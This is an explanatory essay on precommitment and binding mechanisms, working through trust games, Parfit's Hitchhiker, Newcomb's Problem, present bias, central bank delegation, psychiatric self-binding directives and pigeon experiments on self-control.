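# Binding an agent to a commitment before it would defect

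## What goes wrong for an agent that cannot bind itself?

A precommitment is a step an agent takes now that makes one of its later choices certain, or at least more likely, even though the agent may prefer something else by then. The agent can be a person, a firm, a government or, in part of the literature, a computer program. The oldest illustration comes from the *Odyssey*. Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and keep rowing whatever he shouts. Most precommitments are more ordinary, such as signing a contract, leaving a deposit, or making a promise in front of friends. Whatever makes a precommitment hold, such as the rope, the contract or the fear of losing face, is called a binding mechanism.

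The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou argues in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* that some benefits of cooperation and self-control are open only to an agent that can commit to an option it disprefers. This answers the suspicion that commitment is redundant if the agent prefers the option anyway and irrational if it does not. A small game shows how these benefits depend on commitment.

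### A trust game that two parties play once

A partner moves first and either trusts the agent, say by delivering goods before payment, or refuses to deal. If the partner trusts it, the agent either keeps its word or defects. The agent defects when it takes the option that benefits it most at that moment and breaks the commitment or the earlier plan.

| What happens | Agent gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|
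| Partner refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Partner trusts, agent keeps its word | 10 | 5 |
| Partner trusts, agent defects | 13 | −5 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means working out the last choice first. Once the partner has trusted it, the agent gets 13 by defecting and 10 by keeping its word, so it defects. The partner can work this out too, and refuses because trusting would leave it with −5 instead of 0. Both end up with 0, though both would have done better if the agent had been certain to keep its word. A promise alone does not help, because it does not change the agent's payoffs.

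Defecting is worth only 3 more to the agent than honesty, so a fine of slightly over 3 for breaking its word would make honesty the better choice. The partner would then trust the agent, the agent would collect its 10, and nobody would ever levy the fine. Without such a commitment, the agent loses that 10 because of a temptation worth 3, so it would still gain by giving up anything less than 10 to bind itself.

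However, the agent has to install the fine early enough. The *installation point* is when the agent puts the binding mechanism in place, the *reliance point* is when another party predicts the agent or acts on trust in it, and the *choice point* is when the agent can keep the commitment or defect. A fine that the agent installs before the reliance point earns it 10. If the agent waits until after the partner has decided, the fine earns it nothing. Either the partner has refused, so no choice point will come, or the partner has trusted the agent for some other reason, and the fine only costs the agent the extra 3.

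Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a game with much the same difficulty. Both players prefer a joint outcome to what each can secure alone, but whoever moves first, the other has an incentive to cheat. His remedy is for at least one player to be able to commit to not cheating, so that the other can safely go first. Schelling also gives the example of the "right" to be sued, which textbooks list among a corporation's legal privileges. A corporation needs this right because nobody would lend it money otherwise.

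### Parfit's Hitchhiker

The best-known story with this structure goes by the name of Parfit's Hitchhiker, after the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the version that the essay *Precommitments* tells, a traveller's car has broken down in the desert and he is close to death. A driver stops and offers to take him to the city if he promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver happens to be a famous expert on facial expressions who always knows when someone is lying. Suppose the traveller is a calculator, who at every choice does whatever then serves him best. He can see that once he is safe he will gain nothing by paying. The driver sees it as well, in his face, and drives off. A traveller who keeps every promise he makes gets the lift. (Parfit's own version, by the essay's account, simply stipulates that lying is impossible.)

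In this story, the reliance point is in the desert and the choice point is in the city. Unlike the partner in the trust game, the partner here does not have to reason from the payoffs, because he can see what sort of person he is dealing with. A disposition to keep promises can therefore serve the same purpose as the fine, provided that the partner can detect it.

Unlike the infallible driver, real partners can misjudge whether an agent will cooperate. The philosopher David Gauthier called people "translucent", meaning that others can judge their disposition to cooperate better than by guessing, but not with certainty. That may be enough in the trust game. If the partner thinks the agent is honest with probability p, trusting has an expected value of 5p − 5(1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds one half.

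The traveller's case poses a problem only when defecting still comes out ahead after the payoffs include everything the agent cares about, including its conscience. A reader of the essay objected that a rational traveller who values honesty at $1,001 or more would pay without any precommitment. That is true, but such a traveller doesn't face the problem, because paying is still the better option for him once he is in the city.

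### Prisoners and predictors

In the trust game, one party moves after the other. If both move at once, the game becomes the Prisoner's Dilemma. Andreou illustrates it with two bank robbers, each concerned only with his own sentence. The prosecutor can convict both of illegally possessing a firearm, which carries two years. A conviction for armed robbery would add ten. Each can supply decisive evidence against the other, and whoever does so gets a year off. If both stay silent, both serve two years. If both talk, both serve eleven. If only one talks, he serves one year and his partner serves twelve. Talking saves each robber a year whatever the other does, so if both reason correctly, they both talk and serve eleven years, when they could have served two by staying silent.

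The dilemma can arise even among selfless parties, because it requires only that their ends conflict. Andreou borrows a case from Peter Vanderschraaf in which perfectly selfless shipwreck survivors have one biscuit among them. Each wants to leave the whole biscuit to the others, and if they all do, they all starve.

Whether a rational prisoner should talk depends on the theory of rational choice. Two theories dominate the discussion. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. A CDT prisoner talks, because his silence cannot cause the other prisoner to stay silent. An EDT prisoner also talks if he thinks the two choices are unrelated. But suppose the prisoners are so alike that each expects the other to choose as he does,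 with probability q. The EDT prisoner's expected sentence is then 12 − 10q years if he stays silent and 1 + 10q years if he talks, so he stays silent when q is above 0.55.

The two theories disagree more sharply in Newcomb's Problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

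An agent that follows CDT takes both boxes, because its choice cannot now change what is in the opaque box and, whatever the chance that the million is there, taking both yields $1,000 more. An agent that follows EDT takes only the opaque box. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, the expected payoff is $990,000 given that the agent takes one box and $11,000 given that it takes both. With these sums, EDT favours taking one box whenever the predictor is more than 50.05 per cent accurate.

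EDT agents can need binding too. Once he is in the city, the hitchhiker knows that the driver has brought him there. Keeping the $1,000 then has better effects and is better news than paying, so he does not pay under either CDT or EDT. The same holds for the agent in the trust game once it has seen its partner trust it.

### The same trouble within one person

An agent can lose by its own later choices even when no one else is involved. People give extra weight to whatever happens now, a tendency called present bias. For example, someone might count anything she gets today at full value and anything later at half. Between $10 today and $11 tomorrow, she takes the $10, because the $11 counts for only $5.50. If both dates are moved back a year, she compares $5 with $5.50 and prefers to wait. When the year is up, she will want the $10, though she has learned nothing new about the money or her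 needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) illustrates this with two crossing curves, each showing the present value of a reward as its date approaches. When the smaller, earlier reward is close, its curve rises above that of the larger, later one.

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), the economist Robert Strotz worked out when an agent escapes such reversals. His consumer has a fixed stock to spread over time. At each date τ, the consumer ranks plans by adding up the satisfaction at every date t, weighted by a factor λ(t − τ) that depends on how far t is from τ. Strotz proved that a consumer who keeps reconsidering will confirm the original plan only if λ(t) = k^t, with k constant, so that each further year of delay shrinks the weight by the same proportion. Under that rule, 1957 and 1958 have the same relative importance in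 1956 as they have in 1957, so the consumer never has a reason to revise. With any other weighting, the consumer will generally abandon the plan, even if everything turns out as expected.

Andreou treats the successive selves of one person as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Her example is saving for retirement in small amounts. Today's self wants a comfortable old age but would like the later selves to do the saving. If enough of them save, the pension will be adequate without today's contribution, and if they do not, today's contribution will not make up the shortfall. So today's self spends, and each later self can reason the same way, even though they would all prefer everyone saving to no one saving.

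One objection to this is that someone who discounts the future enough to spend today should, it seems, also want next month's self to spend, so the selves would not disagree. Andreou replies that this would follow at a fixed discount rate, but that someone whose rate is steep for the immediate future and flatter further out can want to spend today and also want to save from the next paycheck on. The evidence suggests that this second pattern is the norm.

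### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

The literature has settled on three labels for how agents deal with their own future defection. Hey and Lotito (2007) use them in *Naive, resolute or sophisticated?*, their study of decisions made in stages. A *naive* chooser does not foresee that it will defect. It repeatedly makes the plan that looks best at the time, then drops it. Strotz called this person the spendthrift.

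A *sophisticated* chooser foresees the defection and plans around it. Strotz described two ways to do this. The agent can precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for its future self. Or it can give up on the ideal plan and choose the best plan that it will actually follow, which he called consistent planning. Consistent planning avoids self-deception, but the result can be poor. In the trust game, a consistent planner without a way to bind itself sees that it would defect, expects its partner to see this too, and settles for 0, which is no more than a naive agent gets.

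A *resolute* chooser keeps to its plan even when the plan calls for something it would not choose on its present preferences. The philosophers Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have each argued that rationality sometimes demands this. If they are right, Andreou observes, using locks and penalties may be "a needlessly roundabout route" that only an irrationally irresolute agent has to take. Whether a rational agent can be resolute in this way is disputed. Even if it can, resoluteness alone solves only the one-person problem. In the trust game, the partner must also have grounds, before the reliance point, to believe that the agent is resolute.

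### Where the idea came from

Schelling and Strotz published within months of each other but addressed different problems. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a 1993 recollection, Schelling says he had the idea as a graduate student while reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on game theory, and then saw it in practice during five years of negotiations over foreign aid and military matters. His 1956 essay is mostly about gaining an advantage over an opponent. Its central paradox is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can sell to him for $16,000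 or not at all. The trust game comes from the more cooperative part of the essay, on promises. Late in his career, Schelling applied the same idea to how people manage themselves.

Strotz opened his paper with Odysseus's order to his crew to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The social theorist Jon Elster made the scene the emblem of the subject in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In the traditional picture, a person makes a decision while calm that blocks the decisions he would make in the heat of the moment. In *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (2003), Elster revisited the concept's ambiguities and distinguished strategic precommitment, which aims to change what others do, from nonstrategic precommitment, which concerns only the agent's own conduct.

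### Four conditions for binding in time

Binding helps an agent that would otherwise defect only if the agent foresees the choice, wants to be bound, has the means to do it, and acts before the reliance point.

The spendthrift lacks foresight. The hitchhiker needs it too, because he has to think about the cash machine in the city while he is still dying of thirst.

The motive to bind oneself is less automatic than it looks in the trust game, where the payoffs are 10 and 0. Strotz was puzzled that people do not precommit more often, and he attributed this to uncertainty. Because people do not know what they will want or what opportunities will come up, they also pay to keep their options open. He therefore thought precommitment was only occasionally feasible, even for people who know their own weakness.

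An agent may also want to bind itself but lack the means. Schelling imagined a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly swear never to inform on him. Both want the promise to be binding, but they may find no way to make it so unless the prisoner confesses to a crime that the kidnapper could later expose. Andreou makes the same point about self-control. A suitable commitment device may be hard to identify or obtain, and a procrastinator can put off looking for one just as she puts off the task.

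The deadline for binding depends on the case. When only one person is involved, there is no reliance point, and the agent has until its preferences reverse. The woman choosing between $10 and $11 can still bind herself the evening before, but the next morning she will no longer want to. In the trust game, the deadline is the partner's decision, and in Newcomb's Problem it is the prediction. LessWrong's *Pre-Commitment* reports that people who take both boxes typically grant that an agent could have secured the million by binding itself before the prediction. They hold that afterwards is too late, while people who take one box think it is never too late to secure the million. A predictor can also make its prediction before the agent hears about the boxes.

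## What makes a commitment binding, and what makes one mechanism better than another?

The rope made it impossible for Odysseus to go to the Sirens. The fine in the trust game leaves the agent free to defect but makes it worse off if it does. A definition of binding has to cover both.

### How an earlier act limits a later choice

Most of the literature starts from Jon Elster's definition, which Verbeek (2007) restates in *Rational Self-Commitment*. An agent commits itself if it acts now in a way that removes some of its later options. Binding itself must also be easier and less burdensome than making the right choice later without it. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), Elster grants that people normally prefer more money and more options, so binding makes sense only in the exceptional cases where having less is better.

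The rope clearly fits this definition. The fine also fits if we treat defecting and keeping the whole 13 as a different option from defecting and giving 4 away. A fine of 4 then removes only the first option, since the agent could already end up with 9 by taking the second. Without this distinction, the fine seems to replace defecting for 13 with defecting for 9, which changes the set of options but doesn't shrink it. Elster reasoned similarly about a smoker who tells his friends that he is giving up. According to *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell 2025), a dissertation on whether constitutions can bind, Elster held that the smoker loses the option of smoking without sarcastic comments.

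Rothwell also sets out five tests that Elster proposed in 1979. The agent must take the earlier decision in order to make the later one more likely, so a smoker who merely forgets her cigarettes at home has not bound herself. The later options must not include all the old ones. The earlier decision must set off a causal process in the outside world. It must meet less inner resistance than the later decision would have met without it. Finally, it must be something the agent does, not something it fails to do.

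The test about the outside world excludes bare decisions, and Verbeek disputes it. In his example, Ulysses is an office worker who walks home past a bar called the Sirens. Ulysses knows his friends will call him in and that by then he will prefer to join them. On Elster's view, he must do more than decide, such as take another route. Verbeek thinks the decision can be enough. Verbeek rejects Scott Shapiro's proposal that a genuine decision removes the option of entering the bar, because if it did, anyone could cure weakness of will just by deciding. On Verbeek's account, Ulysses can still enter the bar, but his plan makes it irrational to do so, since he has reason to distrust the judgement he will make at the door.

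A commitment can be *causal*, changing what the agent can do or what it will get, or *rational*, changing what it has reason to do. The causal kind has a practical advantage for the partner in the trust game, because a contract is easier to inspect than a state of mind.

### Extra options or extra willpower

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) similarly distinguishes two notions of the ability to bind oneself. On the first, an agent has extra acts available, each of which leads directly to the outcome of some plan. On the second, the agent has the same acts as any other but enough willpower to carry out whatever it plans.

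Meacham defines the extra acts precisely using decision trees. Each node is a decision problem, which consists of the agent's beliefs, its values and the acts available to it at that point. Each act leads to another node or to a final outcome. A *comprehensive strategy* picks one available act for every decision problem. The *binding closure* of a tree is the same tree with a binding act added at every node for each comprehensive strategy. A binding act takes the agent directly to the outcome it would have reached from that node by following the strategy. An agent can bind itself, in this sense, if its tree contains all these binding acts.

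A woman now prefers $11 in a year and a day to $10 in a year, but when the year is up she will choose the $10. She has nothing to decide now in her original decision tree, because its only fork comes at the end of the year. The binding closure adds acts she can take now, some leading to the $10 and others to the $11. Since she currently prefers the $11, she picks an act that leads to it and never reaches the fork.

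The two notions differ in how much they help. Meacham discusses a case from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, in which Satan offers Eve an apple in infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many pieces. A single piece never makes the difference between accepting finitely many and infinitely many, so she accepts every piece and ends up with −9. If she had binding acts, she could commit herself to taking only the first twenty pieces and get almost 1.

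Willpower would not help an agent as long as she obeys standard decision theory. A plan that agrees with the theory leads to the same outcome she would have reached anyway, and she cannot carry out a plan that conflicts with the theory without violating it.

Binding can also be partial. Meacham defines a partial strategy as one that fixes the agent's choice in some decision problems and leaves it open in others. A partially binding act removes the branches of the decision tree that conflict with this strategy and keeps the rest. The hitchhiker, for example, could bind himself to pay the driver unless a thief has taken his money by the time he reaches the cash machine.

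### What a mechanism can change

In *Commitment*, Collins describes a commitment device as something that changes the value or availability of future options. Elster's longer 1979 list includes changing one's character and avoiding cues that trigger temptation. A convenient way to sort mechanisms is by what they change.

| What changes | Everyday example | In the trust game |
|---|---|---|
| The options | Wiring one's jaws shut to lose weight | The agent pays in advance into an account it cannot reach |
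| The payoffs | Betting a friend that one will stop smoking | The agent owes a fine if it breaks its word |
| The preferences | Building a habit until the temptation fades | The agent comes to value honesty at more than 3 |
| The decision rule | Resolving to follow a plan without reopening it | The agent keeps promises without comparing payoffs |
| Who decides | Giving the car keys to a friend before drinking | A trustee decides whether to release the agent's payment |

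Commitment devices are *hard* if they remove options or impose material penalties, and *soft* if they impose only psychological or social penalties. The smoker's bet is hard if real money is at stake, while his friends' sarcasm is soft.

Elster thought that changing the payoffs and changing the preferences mattered most in everyday life, because physically preventing an act is usually impractical or impossible. The two methods also work well together. A person can use penalties to force herself through a series of actions until they become a habit and she no longer needs the penalties.

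### Handing the decision to someone else

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubted whether giving one's car keys to a friend is binding in Elster's sense. The keys stay out of reach only as long as the friend thinks they should, so the drinker does not fully control what happens. In Waldron's example, a child falls ill at a party where everyone is drunk or has no driving licence, and the friend has to decide whether to give the keys back. Rothwell replies that losing control is the purpose of the arrangement, and that a commitment can be real without leading to the morally best result. Waldron's point still matters when choosing a delegate, because the outcome depends on that person's judgment.

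Monetary policy is the standard large-scale example. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why a government may fail to deliver the low inflation it sincerely plans. Firms and workers agree on wages according to the inflation they expect. Once wages are set, unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper and raises employment, so the government is tempted to create it. Firms and workers foresee this and build higher inflation into wages, so the country ends up with more inflation and no more employment. In the trust game's terms, the wage agreement is the reliance point.

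Kenneth Rogoff's remedy, in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), is to delegate the decision to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In a small model of the same kind, society's loss is π² + (y − 2)², where π is inflation and y is output above its normal level, both in per cent. Society would therefore like output to be 2 per cent above normal. Output rises one for one with unexpected inflation and also moves with random shocks, which have a standard deviation of 2. The banker minimises π² + w(y − 2)², where w is the weight on output.

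People expect the banker to do this, so inflation averages 2w and output averages its normal level whatever w is. A banker who shares society's weights (w = 1) produces average inflation of 2 per cent and an expected loss of 10. One who cares only about inflation (w = 0) eliminates it but does nothing to soften the shocks, and the loss is 8. With w at one half, average inflation is 1 per cent and the loss falls to about 7.2. Rogoff concluded more generally that the delegate should care more about inflation than society does, but not only about inflation. The delegation also has to last, because a government that can dismiss the banker as soon as it dislikes his decision still controls that decision.

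### How large a penalty has to be

Section by section of the trust game, the fine has so far been certain. Suppose instead that someone detects a broken promise with probability d, and that the agent then pays a penalty F. It gets 10 by keeping its word and 13 − dF, on average, by defecting. It therefore keeps its word if

d × F > 3.

The probability of detection, d, times the penalty must exceed the gain from defecting. If the gain is 3, the penalty must be above 5 when d is 0.6 and above 10 when d is 0.3.

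The penalty must be larger if an honest agent can be penalized by mistake. If this happens with probability e, the condition becomes (d − e)F > 3. With d at 0.6 and e at 0.1, the penalty must be above 6, and an honest agent loses at least 0.6 on average. Present bias also raises the required penalty. If an agent counts anything later at half its value, a penalty that arrives long after the gain must be twice as large.

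The agent also has to be able to pay. If it owns only 4, a nominal penalty of 100 is really a penalty of 4, which deters defection only if the detection probability is above 0.75. If the probability is lower, improving detection is the only way to make the penalty work.

### Comparing mechanisms

The strength of a mechanism is the probability that it will hold at the choice point. The strength needed depends on what the other party has at stake. The partner in the trust game needs a probability above 50 per cent, but a partner that stood to lose 45 instead of 5 would need one above 90 per cent.

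Elster came to doubt that constitutions are strong enough to count as binding. In 1979 he had suggested that an electorate uses periodic elections to protect itself against its own impulsiveness. By 2000 he had withdrawn the idea, partly because constitutions may bind other people instead of their makers, and partly because almost nothing outside a society can hold it to its constitution. Rothwell thinks the second worry takes the rope metaphor too literally. Elster's own smoker example shows that a constraint can leave an act possible and still change its consequences.

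The mechanism must also be visible to the partner. If the agent secretly agrees to a fine for defecting, it will keep its word, but the partner won't know this and will refuse to deal. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) wrote that a promise has great power only if others believe the promiser must keep it or make restitution. He imagined abstainers dyeing their hair or tattooing their foreheads so that bartenders would know not to serve them.

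Whether a commitment survives renegotiation depends on who can release the agent from it. Suppose the agent must pay a stranger a fine of 4 if it defects. Once the partner has delivered the goods, the agent can offer the stranger 1 to cancel the contract. The stranger expects to get nothing otherwise, so he accepts, and the agent defects and ends up with 12 instead of 10. A partner that foresees this will not trust the agent. Schelling's house buyer, who bets with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, could buy his way out of the bet in the same way. The problem disappears if the agent owes the fine to the partner. The partner loses 10 if the agent defects, and the agent gains only 3, so no payment would make both agree to cancel.

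A promise to oneself is the extreme case, because the person who makes it can also release herself from it. Schelling offers this as one way to understand why the law does not enforce such promises. In the United States, he explains, a guest at a weight-loss camp can agree to pay only if the managers keep her there, but they may not hold her when she asks to leave, and she cannot sue them afterwards for letting her go. Enlisting in the army is different, because the army has its own interest in keeping the recruit, and the law protects that interest.

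A mechanism's drawbacks include what the agent spends to install it and the freedom the agent gives up. Schelling said that he would pay extra for a hotel room with the television disconnected. Installation time also matters. A person may need years to become reliably honest, but the disposition is then already in place when a stranger offers her a deal. She can sign a contract in an afternoon, but she needs a new one for each deal and must sign it before the other party decides.

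### When circumstances change

The strongest mechanism can be a bad one if keeping the promise might be disastrous. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that keeping its word will leave the agent with −300 instead of 10. If its commitment is absolute, the expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300 = −5.5. The agent would do better to stay unbound and let the partner refuse, which gives it 0.

The absolute commitment could be replaced with a penalty of 5 that the agent is certain to pay if it breaks its word. In ordinary circumstances, defecting then yields 13 − 5 = 8, so the agent still prefers to keep its word and get 10. In the emergency, it defects and pays the penalty. If defecting is still worth 13 before the penalty, the agent gets 8, and its expected payoff is 9.5 + 0.4 = 9.9. The partner now loses 5 in one case out of twenty, but its expected gain is still 4.5, so it still trusts the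 agent. If the partner receives the penalty, it breaks even in the emergency.

Nobody has to verify that there is an emergency, because the agent will accept the penalty only if breaking its word is worth more than 5 to it. Any penalty between 3 and 313 that is certain to be imposed would lead to the same choices, so the parties need only a rough estimate of the size of the disaster.

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), by Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos, studies this trade-off for saving. A consumer expects to be tempted to overspend, but she also expects to learn more about how much she needs to spend. Only she will know this, so a plan with an exception for genuine needs would not work, because her later self could always claim to have one. She therefore has to choose in advance which combinations of spending and saving to allow. Under certain conditions on how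 her needs vary, the best arrangement is a minimum level of saving, above which she is free to choose. The minimum prevents the worst overspending, but it also constrains her when her need is unusually great.

Constitution-makers face the same trade-off when they decide how hard a constitution should be to amend. Elster, quoted by Rothwell, says that framers who try to keep it from becoming "a suicide pact" may make it useless as "a suicide prevention device".

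### Which self has authority?

So far, we have assumed that the earlier self has the better claim. Psychiatric *Ulysses contracts*, also called self-binding directives, make that assumption harder to defend. For instance, a person with bipolar disorder may know that during a manic episode she will refuse the treatment she now wants. While she is well, she writes a directive asking clinicians to admit and treat her even if she objects then.

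*Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviews the reasons for and against these directives in 50 articles. The most common reason in favour, given in 38 articles, was that they promote the patient's autonomy, while the most common reason against, given in 26, was that they diminish it. The review suggests that both sides can be right because they mean different things by autonomy. A directive can protect a patient's ability to live by their long-term plans and considered values, but enforcing it takes away their freedom to do what they want at the moment.

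One compromise is to let the directive apply only once the patient has lost the mental capacity to decide about treatment. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) proposes a model in which enforcement depends entirely on an assessment of that capacity. The patient helps with the assessment by describing in advance how she behaves without capacity. But directives are meant to allow earlier treatment, and the earlier clinicians intervene, the more likely the patient is to still have capacity. The introduction to *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021) identifies this as the main obstacle to a widely accepted model.

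The case for binding is weakest when the later self's judgement is sound. *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy* reports that Dan Brock called precommitment a "tyranny of the present" because autonomy includes the freedom to change one's idea of a good life and act on the new one. *Consent in flux* (2026) applies similar reasoning to people who agree to a brain implant on condition that surgeons later remove it. If someone changes her mind after living with the device and can still make decisions, her current wish should ordinarily carry substantial weight.

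Verbeek's example of an eleven-year-old called Mark shows that a foreseen change of preference is not enough to justify binding. Mark finds girls repulsive but has noticed that older boys do not, and he expects to change too. Unlike Ulysses outside the bar, he has no reason to think his later judgement will be worse, so he has no reason to commit himself to avoiding girls.

Patients' views on self-binding directives largely follow what they believe about their judgement when ill. Stephenson and colleagues cite a survey in which 463 of 565 service users endorsed the directives, and 411 of those gave distorted thinking during illness as their reason. Of the 38 respondents who believed that they kept their capacity when unwell, 26 did not endorse them.

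Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026), in *Ulysses looks back*, describe what they believe is the first reported case of such a directive in use. A woman they call Jessica, who has bipolar disorder, wrote one while she was well. As she became manic, she rejected it and said that she had written it while depressed. Her doctors had in fact paused the drafting because she was depressed, but she completed it after recovering. Clinicians detained her under the Mental Health Act. Almost a year later, she said that clinicians should follow the wishes she expresses when she is well. This is a single case, which the researchers chose partly because it clearly captured the experience of self-binding.

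Even if a person consistently approves afterwards, that may not settle who was right. Schelling discusses a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold down Captain Ahab while a blacksmith sears the stump of his leg with a hot iron. Ahab begs them to stop but later bears them no grudge. Schelling first thought the sailors were obviously right, then wondered what a survivor's gratitude proves, since the person giving thanks no longer faces the iron. He tentatively concluded that he could not weigh the pain against the life, and that he was simply taking sides when he favored the Ahab who wants to live.

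A directive also has to reach the people who must act on it. At least 13 health professionals dealt with Jessica during her crisis, but only two recorded using the document to plan her treatment. It had no binding legal force in England, so they could take it into account but did not have to follow it. Legal force may not be enough either. The Netherlands has had rules for self-binding directives since 2008, yet according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023), few people complete one and clinicians rarely use one to provide compulsory care. One reason, according to Stephenson and colleagues' review, is that getting legal authorisation took so long that the directive could be useless by the time the crisis came.

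## Do people adopt penalties and locks in time, and do these work?

People can bind themselves too late even when they don't have to wait for a court, because the present bias that makes them need a lock also affects their decision to adopt one.

### Why an agent puts off buying a lock

Economists usually model present bias with *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. An agent that will get u₀ today, u₁ tomorrow, u₂ the day after and so on values the whole stream at

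u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

The factor δ measures ordinary impatience and applies again for each day of delay. The factor β applies once to everything that is not immediate, and is below 1 for an agent with present bias. The woman who chose $10 today over $11 tomorrow had a δ of 1 and a β of 0.5, so she gave any later reward half the weight of an immediate one.

Suppose an agent with the same β and δ can choose between 6 on day 2 and 10 on day 3. On day 2 the 6 is immediate and the 10 counts for only 5, so the agent takes the 6. On day 1 both rewards are in the future and count for 3 and 5, so the agent would rather wait for the 10. It would give up as much as 2 on day 1 for a lock that stops it from taking the 6.

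Suppose the lock costs 1 and the agent is sophisticated. On day 0, going without a lock is worth 3 to the agent, and buying one immediately is worth 5 − 1 = 4. Buying one tomorrow is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, because tomorrow's payment also counts for half, so the agent waits. Waiting does no harm if the temptation is certain to come on day 2, because the agent then buys the lock on day 1, its last chance to do so.

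Delay is dangerous if the agent might face the temptation before it can buy the lock. Suppose this happens with probability p. In that case the agent will take the 6, which is worth 3 viewed from day 0. Waiting is now worth 4.5(1 − p) + 3p, or 4.5 − 1.5p, which is more than 4 whenever p is below one third. So even an agent that perfectly predicts its own behavior will accept a chance of almost one in three of losing the 10 to put off a payment of 1 for a day.

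A cheaper lock shortens the delay. If the lock costs c, the agent waits whenever the risk p is below c/(4 − c). If the lock costs 0.2, the agent waits only when the risk is below about 5 per cent, and if the lock is free, the agent takes it immediately.

### Second-order procrastination

A naive agent expects to weigh the two rewards on day 2 as it weighs them now. It therefore sees no use for a lock, never compares dates, and takes the 6 when the time comes.

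An agent can also foresee the temptation and still wrongly trust itself to buy the lock tomorrow. Suppose that each day there is a 10 per cent chance that the temptation arrives before the agent can buy. Since 10 per cent is below one third, the agent puts off buying today, and it does the same every day after for the same reason. After 30 days, the chance that the temptation has arrived while the agent had no lock is about 96 per cent.

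A sophisticated agent loses less by stalling, because it realises that its later selves will be tempted to stall too. Buying in k days is worth 3 + 1.5 × 0.9^k to it, which is more than the 4 it gets from buying now only if k is three or less. If it does not expect to buy within three days, it buys now.

Andreou calls putting off the remedy in this way *second-order procrastination*. She uses the idea to answer the cynical view that someone who neglects an available device must be a hypocrite who never cared about the goal. The agent in the example fits her answer, because its wish to be bound is sincere. On every day that it fails to buy the lock, it values having one at 4 and going without at 3.

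### Why refusing a lock can be sensible

Strotz attributed the scarcity of precommitment to uncertainty, and Laibson (2015) quantified the idea in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* In his model, a person has to do a single task, such as joining a pension plan. The task takes an hour, and the cost of that hour to her varies from day to day around an average of $20. Each day of delay also costs her a fixed sum. Before the first day, she can commit to doing the task that day, whatever the hour turns out to cost. Laibson sets β at 0.7, which is typical of published estimates.

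In his main illustration, delay costs $5 a day and the hour costs anything from $0 to $40. Solving the model for these values shows that, without the deadline, she does the task on the first day when the hour costs less than about $14.70. She can expect to lose about $16 in all, including the cost of delay. A person without present bias would do the task on any day when the hour costs up to $20 and could expect to lose $15, so her bias costs her about $1. The deadline would cost her $20 on average, because it may fall on a day when she is busy. That is about $4 more than she loses by procrastinating, so she is right to turn the deadline down even when it is free.

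The deadline appeals to her only if delay costs enough to matter but not so much that she would act at once anyway, and only if the cost of her time is fairly predictable. If the deadline also costs her $5 in hassle and fees, she almost never wants it. Partial naivety makes her want it even less often. If she thinks her β is 0.85, she underestimates how much she will procrastinate and so sees less to gain from a deadline. Laibson calls commitment "a hothouse flower" and points out that very little of it has arisen in the market without the direct involvement of behavioural economists or their students.

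His model covers a single task in which delay does modest harm, and the gains from a lock could be far larger for someone who is losing her job because of her drinking. Still, the model predicts that people should take up free devices much more readily than devices with even a small price, and experiments can test this.

### Pigeons that give up a choice

Rachlin and Green (1972), in *Commitment, choice and self-control*, showed that an animal will remove a temptation if it gets the chance early enough. When pigeons chose between two seconds of access to grain at once and four seconds of access after a four-second delay, they invariably took the smaller, immediate reward.

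The experimenters then added an earlier choice between two paths, both of which began with a wait of T seconds. One path led to the same choice as before, and the other led only to the larger, delayed reward. When T was short, the birds picked the path that kept the choice open and then took the smaller reward. When T was long, they picked the path that led only to the larger reward.

Crossing discount curves predict this reversal. Suppose a reward's value is its size divided by one plus the delay in seconds. At the moment of choice, the smaller reward is worth 2 and the larger one 4/5. T seconds earlier, they are worth 2/(1 + T) and 4/(5 + T), so the larger one is worth more once T exceeds 3. The cruder quasi-hyperbolic formula has one sudden drop between now and later, so with a β of 0.5 the bird should prefer the larger reward as soon as neither is immediate.

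Choosing a lock is not in itself a sign of foresight. A pigeon that has tried both options many times can choose the lock because it has learned what each option leads to, without understanding its own weakness. The experimenters also chose the timing for the birds, offering the lock while both rewards were still far enough away.

A penalty was less reliable at keeping the birds to their commitment. In *Commitment using punishment* (1996), pigeons could choose a path on which taking the smaller reward would bring punishment. The smaller reward was still available, and the birds occasionally chose this path, took the smaller reward anyway and were punished.

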